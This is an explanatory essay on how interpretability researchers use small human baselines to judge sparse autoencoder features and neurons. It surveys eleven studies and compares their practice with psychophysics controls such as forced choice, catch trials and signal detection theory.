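# Methodological weaknesses of small human baselines in interpretability research

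## What is a human baseline in interpretability research, and what rests on it?

A human baseline in interpretability research is a set of human judgements about the internal parts of a neural network, against which researchers compare a method, a model or an automated judge. Interpretability research tries to work out what those parts respond to and what they do. The parts of a trained network are not labelled, so when a researcher claims that one of them detects French text, the usual check is to have a person look at examples. That person is often one of the paper's authors, and the examples often cover a few dozen parts out of many thousands.

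### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation for that input. The texts on which a neuron has a high activation often have nothing in common, so comparing them is an obvious but unreliable way to interpret a network neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

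One possible cause is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in activation space. This can work because most concepts are absent from most inputs, so the combinations rarely interfere with each other.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites the list of activations **x** as a sum:

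$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant offset, each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly feature i is active on this input. Training rewards close reconstruction and penalises activity, so only a few of the fᵢ are above zero at any moment. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, split 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. An average of fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word). One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Neurons, features and the channels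 of image networks are all *units*, meaning parts of a network that somebody wants to interpret.

Researchers have not settled on what makes a unit interpretable. Bricken and colleagues ask that a description of the inputs that activate a feature make sense across varied data, and that the feature's effects on the model's output fit that description. A description has specificity if the concept is present whenever the feature is active, and sensitivity if the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) do not require a description. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating examples from others, whether or not the person can put that meaning into words.

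### One feature, four tasks

Suppose an SAE contains a feature that is active on the names of musical instruments. It is strongly active on "cello" and "trumpet", and weakly active on "organ" in "organ donor", where the word doesn't refer to an instrument. A *rater* is a person who judges such a feature, whether author, expert, student or paid crowdworker. A *trial* is one response by a rater to some material, such as one choice made after looking at five snippets. Four kinds of task are common.

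The simplest method is to rate interpretability on a scale. The rater reads snippets on which the instrument feature is active, forms a hypothesis and gives a score. In Bricken and colleagues' study, co-author Adam Jermyn did the rating blinded. The rubric covered his confidence in an explanation, how well the activations and the effects on output fitted it, and how specific it was. He scored 412 bands of activation strength across 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis. The median band of a feature scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A rating scale has no chance level. If a rater misreads the instrument feature as "words from concert reviews" and confidently gives it a 12, the procedure does not reveal the mistake.

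In a description task, the rater writes down what the feature responds to. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had contractors write descriptions of neurons as a human baseline for machine-written ones. A description can be too broad or too narrow. For the instrument feature, "music" is too broad because it also covers "melody", and "string instruments" is too narrow because it leaves out the trumpet. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every real activation but also many false ones. Description tasks also have no chance level, and a description gets a score only when someone uses it for a task.

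Raters are usually asked to predict activation. They get a description of the feature and some new texts, and say where the feature will be active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this task for language models, which a person could also do. In simulation, the predictor assigns an activation strength to every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations, so uninformed guessing scores about zero. In detection, the predictor says whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some words in the text are marked, and the predictor says whether the marks are in the right place. Chance in the yes-or-no versions depends on the mix of texts. If one in ten activates the feature, a rater who always answers no is right 90% of the time. Showing texts in pairs removes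 that problem. In *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), raters saw one text that strongly activates the feature and one that does not activate it at all, and said which was which. This is a *forced choice*, meaning that raters pick from a fixed set with one correct option, and with two options chance is exactly 50%.

An *autointerpretability score* measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from an explanation that a language model also wrote. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of claims that SAE features are interpretable, describes Anthropic's version, which is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on new text.

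Intruder detection needs no description. The rater sees, for example, four snippets that mention a violin, an oboe, a harp and a drum kit, and a fifth about a tax return, and picks the one that does not belong. With five options, as in Paulo and Belrose's version for SAE features, chance accuracy is 20%. The difficulty depends a good deal on the intruder. A rater who has understood only "something musical" will spot the tax return but may miss a snippet about a singer.

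The task comes from work on topic models, which are statistical models that describe a collection of documents through "topics", each a list of probable words. Users mostly assumed that the topics were meaningful. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this assumption with a task they called word intrusion. They took a topic's five most probable words and added a sixth that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that rarity alone would not give it away. Most people immediately spot *apple* in *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, but in *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire* they can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. Eight crowdworkers completed each set of ten tasks, and a topic's score was the share of them who picked the added word. Of three kinds of topic model, the one that generally did best on the standard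 automatic measure, predicting unseen documents, produced the topics that people found least coherent. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) later classed intrusion as a form of prediction task, since the person has to tell a model's real output from a corrupted copy.

### Three jobs for the same judgements

The topic-model study shows the value of human baselines, because people caught what the automatic measure had missed. But it used their judgements to compare models, which is only one of three uses for such judgements.

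One use of a human baseline is to measure interpretability directly. Bricken and colleagues use their median of 12 to argue that the typical feature is quite interpretable in absolute terms.

Another use is to rank methods or kinds of unit. The same ratings, 12 against 0, also support the claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons. The things a study compares are its *conditions*. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), for example, had three: texts that really activate a feature, texts written for a different, randomly chosen feature, and texts that a language model wrote to match the feature but failed to activate it. Raters compared 102 texts with known activating examples without knowing which condition each text came from. They judged 83% of the real texts and 79% of those written to match the feature indistinguishable from the examples, so badly written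 texts did not cause most of the failures to activate.

The remaining use of a human baseline is to justify relying on an LLM judge, a language model that rates or scores in place of people. As Paulo and colleagues point out, nobody can read through millions of features by hand, so researchers check the judge against people on a small sample and then let it score the rest. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the "gold standard" and hold that a language model's verdicts are valid only so far as they correlate strongly with it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two researchers rate 40 features, found correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's scores, and then relied on the judge for an experiment with 250 features. *C2R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, reports a 97.3% match between three raters and the judge on 30 features, and concludes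 that the judge is a suitable substitute for human raters.

When a human baseline is used to justify relying on a judge, every later score from that judge depends on the baseline. Other evidence is limited. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) write that evaluations of SAEs for image models rely largely on proxy measures or informal inspection. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of language models and found that differences in aims and settings complicate any conclusion about how well SAEs work.

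### How one error can spoil one job and spare another

The human study in He and colleagues is a convenient test case. Three raters each judged 50 pairs of texts for each of five ways of describing features. Average scores ranged from 31 out of 50 correct for the standard descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features, to 43.67 for the paper's own method.

If the non-activating texts had been too easy to spot, and every method had gained five undeserved correct answers, the true scores would range from 26 to about 39, where chance is 25. The study would then be badly wrong as a direct measurement, because the Neuronpedia descriptions would be nearly worthless instead of fairly useful. The ranking would stay the same, because every method gained the same amount. But if the texts had been so easy that all five methods scored close to the maximum of 50, the scores would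 be too similar to rank the methods.

The researchers' method beat the descriptions by Claude, Anthropic's language model, by three answers in 50, so a bias of that size in its favour would account for the whole lead. They hid the names of the methods and shuffled the order, which is the right protection against such bias. Random error matters most where the gaps are small. The two weakest methods differ by two answers out of 150, too few to rank one above the other. The best and worst differ by 38, which is hard to attribute to chance.

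A judge licensed by its correlation with human ratings can still be off by a constant amount. If it gives every feature one point less than people do, it still correlates perfectly with them. This matters if there is a pass mark, but not if the judge only has to rank SAEs. Liu and colleagues, who count 4 out of 5 as a pass, sensibly report agreement on passes as well (95.0% and 92.5%). Random error in the human ratings usually lowers the correlation, so a careless baseline is likely to make a good judge look worse than it is. Errors that people and the model share raise the correlation and make the judge look better than it is. For example, if both see only the strongest examples of the instrument feature, they will agree on "musical instruments" and both miss the organ donors.

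That last case shows the difference between reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how far a repeated measurement, or another rater, would give the same scores. Liu and colleagues' two raters came within one point of each other on 37 of 40 features, which is evidence of reliability. *Validity* is how far the scores measure what researchers say they measure, and raters can agree completely on scores that lack it. Bricken and colleagues recognized this weakness in their own earlier work, which had looked mostly at the examples that activated neurons most strongly. Many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning in such examples, so the new study sampled the whole range of activation. Machine-written descriptions have the same problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took GPT-4's descriptions of neurons literally, as claims that a neuron is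 active on all texts about a concept and on no others, and found high error rates even among those with the highest confidence.

Templeton and colleagues report features related to deception, power-seeking and security holes in code, and they warn against reading too much into the mere existence of these features. Anyone who wanted to monitor a model through a "deception feature" would need that label to be right, and the label comes either from a person's reading of examples or from a judge accepted on the basis of such readings.

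Four practices in small baselines can introduce these errors. The first is using authors as raters. Authors know the material better than anyone they could hire, but they also know which result they want. If they are equally generous to everything, they raise the overall scores without changing the ranking.

Fewer trials per feature mean more random error. After five intruder trials on the instrument feature, a rater's score can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and one lucky guess raises it by 20 points.

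*Carryover* is the effect of earlier trials on later responses. A rater who works out on the third trial that the feature is about instruments still knows it on the ninth, so later answers partly measure memory. This can raise scores in all conditions or favour whichever condition came last.

The fourth practice is to omit *blinding*, so that raters know which condition each item comes from. Raters who can see which descriptions come from the new method may favour them, knowingly or not, and favouring one condition can distort the ranking.

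## How do interpretability papers usually build their human baselines?

A human baseline is often a small part of a paper about something else, such as a new way to train SAEs or describe features. Researchers add a study with people to check that the results make sense. The table below compares eleven such studies from 2023 to 2026.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) traced which features a small language model uses for a given task. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu et al., 2025) assigned each word in a text to one vector from a learned list and treated each vector as a concept. It compared this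 method with LACOAT, a 2024 method that finds concepts by clustering and had its own small human study.

The eleven studies, all of which concern language models, are a purposive sample. Some are well known, and others came from a search for recent papers with a human evaluation. The sample can show that a practice is common, but it can't be used to estimate how often the practice occurs across the field. In the table, "Not stated" means that the description of the human study doesn't give the information, and a dash means that there is no entry.

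| Study | Raters | Units or items | Material per unit or item | Blinding | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Contractors; one person for a set of puzzles | — | — | — | — |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One author | 162 features and neurons | 412 bands of activation in all | Yes | Impossible with one rater |
| Kissane and colleagues, 2024 | Two authors | 30 features for each of 14 SAEs | Top 20 examples, plus some with weaker activation | Not stated | Not stated |
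| Marks and colleagues, 2024 | Machine learning researchers, number not stated | 30 in each of four groups; not stated for two random groups | Top tokens, effects of removing the unit, example texts | Not stated | Not stated |
| LACOAT, 2024 | Four annotators | 50 sentences | — | — | — |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | Not stated | 81 descriptions | At least 5 texts each, 700 in all | Not stated | Not stated |
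| *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025 | At least one author, number not stated | 102 items | One new text beside several known examples | Yes | Not stated |
| Garg and colleagues, 2025 | 14 annotators, background not stated | 19 sentences | One word cloud per method | Model's prediction hidden; method not stated | Yes |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Three raters | — | 50 pairs of texts for each of five methods | Yes | — |
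| *C²R*, 2026 | Three paid annotators from a university | 30 features | 450 predictions per rater | Not stated | Not stated |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Two SAE researchers | 40 features | Three ratings and one label | Yes | Yes |

The known rater counts range from one to four, except in Garg and colleagues' study, which used 14. Studies commonly use thirty units per condition. Four studies clearly hid the information most likely to bias their raters, and two report how well their raters agreed. Readers can't tell whether the others took these steps without reporting them.

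### Who does the rating

In at least three of the studies, authors did some or all of the rating. Adam Jermyn rated everything in Bricken and colleagues' study, two authors did the rating in Kissane and colleagues' study, and Katherine Tian helped annotate the items in the feature-sensitivity study.

Bills and colleagues, at OpenAI, hired contractors to write explanations of neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, and to evaluate explanations. GPT-4 also wrote an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation. Just over 1,000 of GPT-4's explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. More capable models wrote better explanations, but Bills and colleagues found that even GPT-4 did worse than people.

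In that comparison, the human explanations are a target for GPT-4 to beat. If the contractors were hurried or careless, careful people would have beaten GPT-4 by more, so the conclusion that GPT-4 had room to improve would still hold. For a set of "neuron puzzles", invented neurons with a known explanation, the human baseline came from one person, Rajan Troll. One person's success can show that a puzzle is solvable, but not how well people do in general.

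Paulo and colleagues reported in 2025 that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those written by a human. They studied SAE features rather than neurons, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress on the same task. The results do show that a finding of "worse than humans" applies to the particular models and units tested.

Marks and colleagues recruited their raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They call these raters crowdworkers, though the word usually means anonymous people hired through an online marketplace. Each rater saw the tokens that most activated a unit, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the unit was switched off, and example texts with the activations shaded in blue. The rater then wrote a description and gave two scores from 0 to 100, one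 for interpretability and one for the complexity of the meaning.

Randomly chosen neurons received an average interpretability score of 32.6, and randomly chosen features received 52.8. The features that mattered most for subject-verb agreement scored 62.3, and those that mattered most for classifying biographies by profession scored 81.5. The neurons that mattered most for the same two tasks scored only 30.2 and 36.0.

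General leniency can't explain this pattern. The 45-point gap between features and neurons on the biography task is very large, but the smaller gaps are harder to assess. Random features and grammar features differ by less than ten points, and without the number of ratings or their spread, readers can't tell how likely a difference of that size would be by chance.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of raters influenced the results, and expect that a random sample of people would have varied more. They also noticed that raters tended to make the mistake of labeling a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooking grammar, such as "plural nouns". Features for verb agreement are largely grammatical, so raters who looked for topics may have found them less interpretable than they are, which would distort the comparison between tasks.

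The project also released human labels for 722 features, which have a different limitation in that many features share the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found only 235 distinct labels among them. The most common, "plural nouns", covers 101 features, and 82.1% of features share their label with at least one other. The labels average about three words. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, and the label provides about 6.65 of them. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among 2^2.85 ≈ 7.2 features.

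The labels could still be correct, since a hundred features could all respond to plural nouns, particularly as the SAEs cover several layers of the model. "Plural nouns" may also be precise enough for someone who wants to follow the main steps of a grammatical computation. But if two features differ in which plural nouns they respond to, a rater who labels both "plural nouns" has missed the difference, and perfect agreement between raters wouldn't reveal that.

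There is also evidence that such coarse readings can be good enough. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the features the classifier relied on and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced test data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to guessing. Somebody who misread most of the features could hardly have achieved this. But gender is easy to recognise in text, so the experiment is weaker evidence about abstract features.

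### How much the raters look at

Kissane and colleagues had two authors inspect 30 randomly sampled features for each SAE, leaving out features that almost never activate. For each feature, the rater looked at the 20 texts with the highest activation and some with weaker activation. The interface also showed which earlier words contributed to the activation and which next words the feature made more likely. The raters then decided whether the feature had a clear explanation. They used a fairly strict standard, such as requiring a clear pattern in all 20 top texts and in the texts with weaker activation.

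In GPT-2 Small, they judged 80% of the features interpretable on average across its 12 layers. The figures for single layers run from 60% to 97%. Unusually for such a study, Kissane and colleagues give a confidence interval for each SAE. If *x* of 30 features are interpretable, the 95% interval contains every true share *p* that satisfies both conditions:

$$P(\mathrm{Bin}(30,p) \geq x) > 0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\mathrm{Bin}(30,p) \leq x) > 0.025$$

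Here Bin(30, *p*) is the number of interpretable features in a random draw of 30. The interval excludes any share that would make the observed count very unlikely. In layer 8 the raters accepted 18 of 30 features, which gives an interval from 40.6% to 77.3%. In layer 5 they accepted 24, which gives 61.4% to 92.3%. The intervals overlap so much that it is uncertain which layer has the larger share of interpretable features.

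Thirty features per SAE is a small sample for ranking layers, but it is adequate for the broader claim that most features are interpretable. The 12 layers together provide 360 features, so the sampling error around 80% is only about four percentage points.

These intervals account only for sampling error in the choice of features. If both raters were too generous, the intervals would be equally narrow around the wrong value. Kissane and colleagues expect errors in both directions, because a rater may be overconfident about a feature with several meanings or may miss an abstract pattern that the display does not make obvious. The two raters inspected the 30 features "collectively". Whether they divided the features between them or discussed each one, they produced no independent pairs of judgements from which to calculate agreement. Kissane and colleagues published the displays for the GPT-2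 features, so other people can repeat the ratings.

Kissane and colleagues tested one feature much more thoroughly. It seemed to activate when a word that had earlier preceded "board" appeared again, such as "black" after "blackboard". They wrote a simple program to detect this pattern and compared its output with the feature's activations. In a million tokens they found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive, and they checked all of them by hand. In these places "board" was clearly the wrong next word, often because the text contained a stronger repetition of something else. They also tested the alternative explanation that the feature activates whenever the model predicts "board". A sentence about fingernails on a chalk(board) did not activate it unless "chalkboard" had already appeared. This is much better evidence than a quick look at 20 examples, but it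 covers only one feature.

Garg and colleagues instead used many raters on little material. They took 19 sentences from a set of film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative. For each sentence, they found the word that mattered most to the model's decision, looked up the concept their method had assigned to it, and made a word cloud of the other words with that concept. They made word clouds for the clustering method in the same way. Fourteen annotators saw only the word clouds, guessed whether the model had classified the review as positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

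One strength of the task is that it has a correct answer, so annotators can be marked wrong even when they are confident. Another is that the sentences included roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications of each kind, so a word cloud reflecting only the review's true sentiment would not be enough to match the model. Annotators matched the model 78.20% of the time with the new method and 54.14% with clustering. Guessing gives about 50%. Their average confidence was 8.44 with the new method and 5.98 with clustering.

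The study also reports agreement as a kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this formula, *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, was 0.864 for the new method and 0.59 for clustering.

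Fourteen people judging 19 sentences give 266 answers per method, but with such strong agreement, the thirteenth and fourteenth people add little information. By a standard formula for clustered answers, with kappa as a stand-in for the correlation between answers to the same sentence, the 266 answers are equivalent to roughly 266 / (1 + 13 × 0.864) ≈ 22 independent ones. Measured in sentences, the result is about 15 of 19 against about 10 of 19. This difference is promising, but a different draw of 19 sentences could easily make it smaller or larger.

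### Checks on the ratings

A study can also include items for which the researchers already know how a careful rater should answer. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* did this well. Its 102 items were 62 texts that a language model had written to match a feature but that failed to activate it, 24 texts that do activate the feature, and 16 texts written for a different feature. A rater judged each text to be "indistinguishable" from the known examples, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated".

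Raters put 96% of the genuine texts in the top two categories and all 16 mismatched texts in the bottom two, so they were evidently paying attention and could do the task. They called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. They judged 83% of the genuine texts indistinguishable, which is a realistic ceiling, so the 79% for the failed texts looks high.

That 83% is 20 of the 24 genuine texts, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 95%. The study only needs to rule out that most of the failed texts are poor, and the contrast with the mismatched texts is large enough for that, though it can't establish that the failed texts are exactly as good as the genuine ones. The lack of an agreement figure is also a minor weakness, since unreliable raters would have reduced the difference between the two sets of control texts.

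The researchers restricted this study to features with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, partly because people find such features easier to assess, so the result applies to clear features. They also looked at some features with low autointerpretability scores and high sensitivity, found that these seemed interpretable, and attributed the low scores to noise in the automatic method. They may well be right, but this was an informal judgement by people who knew what they were looking at, whereas the experiment in the same paper was carefully blinded.

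Liu and colleagues give the fullest account of agreement between raters among the sampled papers. Their system describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats and make words such as "cute" more likely. Two researchers with experience of SAEs each rated 40 features without knowing the system's scores or each other's answers. They rated how well the input and output descriptions each fitted, and how plausible the connection was, on a five-point scale. They also labelled the connection: "equivalent" if input and output express the same concept, "shift" if they express different but related concepts, and "break" if the raters saw no coherent connection.

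The two researchers agreed closely on plausibility, with a kappa of 0.841 when large disagreements were penalised more than small ones. When Liu and colleagues reduced the ratings to pass or fail, the two agreed on 37 of 40 features, with a kappa of 0.826. The researchers agreed on the label for only 28 of the 40, with a kappa of 0.576.

The lower figure matters because one of the paper's main findings depends on the labels. A language model sorted features into the same three classes, and Liu and colleagues report that 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions were not "equivalent". The two experts disagreed on three labels in ten, so that percentage is quite uncertain, although some of their disagreements may be between "shift" and "break", which would not affect it. The human study compares the system's plausibility scores with people's ratings but reports no such comparison for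 the labels, so the plausibility scores are better validated than the 70.7%.

Liu and colleagues deliberately chose 40 features with a mix of low, middle and high system scores. This is sensible for a small sample, because a random draw might contain hardly any bad descriptions. But a wide spread of quality tends to raise correlations, since raters and systems easily agree on which descriptions are terrible and which are excellent. The correlations of about 0.8 between the system and people might be lower in a random sample.

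### Why researchers keep the studies small

The most obvious reason human baselines are small is cost. At one minute per feature, a million features would take a person about eight years of full-time work. Paulo and colleagues' automatic method generates a million descriptions for about $200. Klotz and colleagues avoid new human studies by comparing features of image models with existing human labels for the images.

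The time required explains why nobody rates every feature, but not why a study stops at 30 or 40. At three minutes each, 300 features would take 15 hours, which is modest compared with the work of training SAEs. Jermyn alone rated 162 features and neurons in 2023.

The need for expertise is a better reason for having few raters. Raters who judge how a feature changes the probabilities of the next word have to understand what that means, and Marks and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used researchers from the field. Other tasks require much less expertise. The three annotators in *C²R* had high-school-level English, and they described features and predicted activations, as the language model had done. None of these studies tested whether a different kind of rater would have given different answers.

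Garg and colleagues argue most explicitly that a small study is enough. They reason that interpreting word clouds is demanding, so a larger set of sentences could tire annotators and make their answers less reliable. They chose their 19 sentences to cover correct and incorrect predictions of both kinds, and all 14 annotators judged every sentence. They take the kappa of 0.864 as strong evidence of reliability. They also cite LACOAT, which used 50 sentences and four annotators, and their own evaluation by four language models, which covered more models and datasets.

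Fatigue is a fair reason to limit how many sentences each person sees, but not how many the study covers. With 14 people still annotating 19 sentences each, Garg and colleagues could have covered about 88 different sentences with three annotators per sentence. The high kappa supports this design, because when people agree this well, three opinions on a sentence are nearly as informative as 14. Agreement on the 19 sentences is also not evidence that they are typical of the rest.

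The language-model judges only partly fill the gap. Garg and colleagues measured how closely the four judges' rankings of the methods agreed, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which they count 0.7 as strong agreement. Agreement was 0.900 on a dataset of toxic comments, but only 0.475 on the film reviews that the people had judged and 0.225 on news articles. Like the human annotators, though, the judges rated the new method highest on average.

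Researchers justify their small samples by explaining that more ratings would be expensive or tiring, but they don't say how large a difference their study had to detect or how many features that would take. Kissane and colleagues come closest, since their intervals let readers judge what conclusions 30 features can support.

### What has changed since 2023

The later studies more often collect several independent judgements of the same material. Bricken and colleagues used one rater, and Kissane and colleagues used a joint verdict from two. Garg and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each had two or more people judge the same items separately. Agreement figures appear in studies from 2025 and 2026. More of the later tasks also have a correct answer or include known control items, so researchers can catch a rater who is confidently wrong. Some of these differences may be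 due to which studies were chosen, since the sample is only eleven hand-picked studies.

Blinding shows no such trend. Bricken and colleagues blinded their rater in 2023, but the description of the human study in *C²R* (2026) doesn't mention blinding. The description reports how often the three annotators matched the language model, but not how often they matched each other.

Samples have not grown either. Jermyn's 2023 sample had 162 units, compared with 40 features in Liu and colleagues and 30 in *C²R*. Those 30 came from two kinds of SAE at five levels of sparsity, or about three per combination if they were spread evenly. That sample is large enough for a rough check of the judge overall, but too small to show whether the judge treats the two kinds of SAE differently, which matters because the paper uses the judge to compare them.

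Some recent papers still omit basic facts about their raters. Paulo and colleagues used human scores for 81 descriptions to compare five automatic scoring methods, but they don't give the number of raters. Fuzzing matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and a method based on text embeddings matched them worst, with 0.32. That gap is unlikely to depend on who the raters were, but a single careless rater could decide the order of simulation, at 0.60, and detection, at 0.59.

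No common standard requires researchers to report how they build their human baselines. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe its standards as still evolving and propose a shared framework for evaluating claims about how models work.

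## How do psychophysicists run such studies, and what did they find for network units?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and in particular what they can tell apart. To find out how well someone sees faint patterns, a psychophysicist shows a pattern on the left or right of a screen hundreds of times, at different contrasts. She records how often the person picks the correct side instead of asking how visible the patterns seem. The person's threshold is the contrast at which they reach a fixed accuracy, such as 75%.

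Since 2020, researchers mostly based in Tübingen, Germany, have applied this approach to the units of image networks. The physical quantity is now a unit's activation, and the studies test whether a person who has seen examples of what activates a unit can tell which of two new images activates it more. These studies use controls that most of the baselines in the previous section lack.

### What each control is for

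A rating mixes two things: how well a rater can tell fitting material from other material, and how willing the rater is to say that something fits. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such judgements, separates them. Suppose each text gives a rater an impression of how well it fits a unit, and that this impression is a noisy number *x*. For texts that don't fit, *x* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For texts that fit, the mean is *d′*, so a larger *d′* means that the rater can tell the two kinds apart better. A rater who judges one text at a time accepts it if *x* is above a personal cut-off *c*:

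$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{fits}) = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{does not fit}) = \Phi(-c)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two raters who both have *d′* = 1. A lenient rater with *c* = 0 accepts 84% of the fitting texts and 50% of the others. A strict rater with *c* = 1 accepts 50% and 16%. The lenient rater makes the unit look far more interpretable, although both understand it equally well. In a forced choice between one text of each kind, the rater picks the text with the higher *x*, and the cut-off drops out:

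$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Both raters are now right 76% of the time.

Forced choice has its own biases. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that raters may favour one position. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* describes a subtler bias, in which inexperienced observers let earlier trials influence their next choice, for instance by avoiding the position that was correct last time. Researchers therefore randomise the position of the correct answer. The influence of earlier trials may still reduce accuracy somewhat, but it no longer pushes raters towards the right or the wrong option.

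Practice trials are a way to check that raters understand the instructions, because a low score caused by misreading them looks the same as a low score caused by an uninterpretable unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave participants blocks of four easy practice trials with feedback and let them continue only after they had answered a whole block correctly.

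Psychophysicists detect inattention with catch trials, which have an obvious answer and appear at random among the real trials. In the first of the Tübingen studies, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) made one of the two answer images an exact copy of an example image for their catch trials. Their raters missed 2 of 180 catch trials in one experiment and 13 of 736 in another, so inattention can't explain many of the errors on the real trials.

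Researchers should also set rules for excluding raters before they collect any data. Otherwise they can keep dropping raters, perhaps without noticing, until the result looks right. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues set five rules in advance. A rater had to pass the practice within five attempts, answer two of three catch trials correctly, choose each side at least once, spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions, and finish within a plausible time. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected 133,310 trials from crowdworkers and kept 76,000. They discarded 43% of the trials, so different rules could easily have changed the averages.

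The last control is the number of trials. If a rater's true accuracy is *p*, the score from *n* independent trials has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true accuracy of 80%, this is about 13 percentage points after 10 trials and 2 points after 400.

### Why psychophysicists accept a few observers

The small number of raters in interpretability baselines would not by itself surprise a psychophysicist, because vision scientists often publish data from two or three observers, many of them lab members who know what the experiment is about. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends this tradition against journals that reject small samples automatically. It notes that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that Gustav Fechner, one of the founders of psychophysics, was the main observer in his own experiments. Both men's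 results have held up for more than a century.

Their central argument is that the unit of replication is the individual, not the group. Each observer does enough trials for the researcher to test the hypothesis on that person alone. Each additional observer therefore serves as a replication, and readers can see whether the results agree across observers. *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks* uses this design, with five or six people per experiment and 5,940 trials from each.

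Smith and Little illustrate the argument with a simulation of four people who each contribute 400 response times in each of four conditions. Testing each person separately detects an effect in those who have it more than 90% of the time. An analysis of the group average does equally well when all four people have the effect, but its detection rate drops to about 30% when even one of them lacks it. Adding people eventually raises the detection rate again, but the group analysis still doesn't show that people differ.

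The historical part of the case is weaker. Fechner and Ebbinghaus are famous because their results survived, and Smith and Little admit that this makes them a biased choice of examples. Smith and Little also claim that vision science has escaped psychology's replication crisis, but this is their own judgment, and they don't cite a count of replications. They also credit other practices in vision science, such as using practised observers, adjusting the stimuli to each person's threshold, and testing models that make exact numerical predictions. Interpretability researchers who use small samples follow few of these practices.

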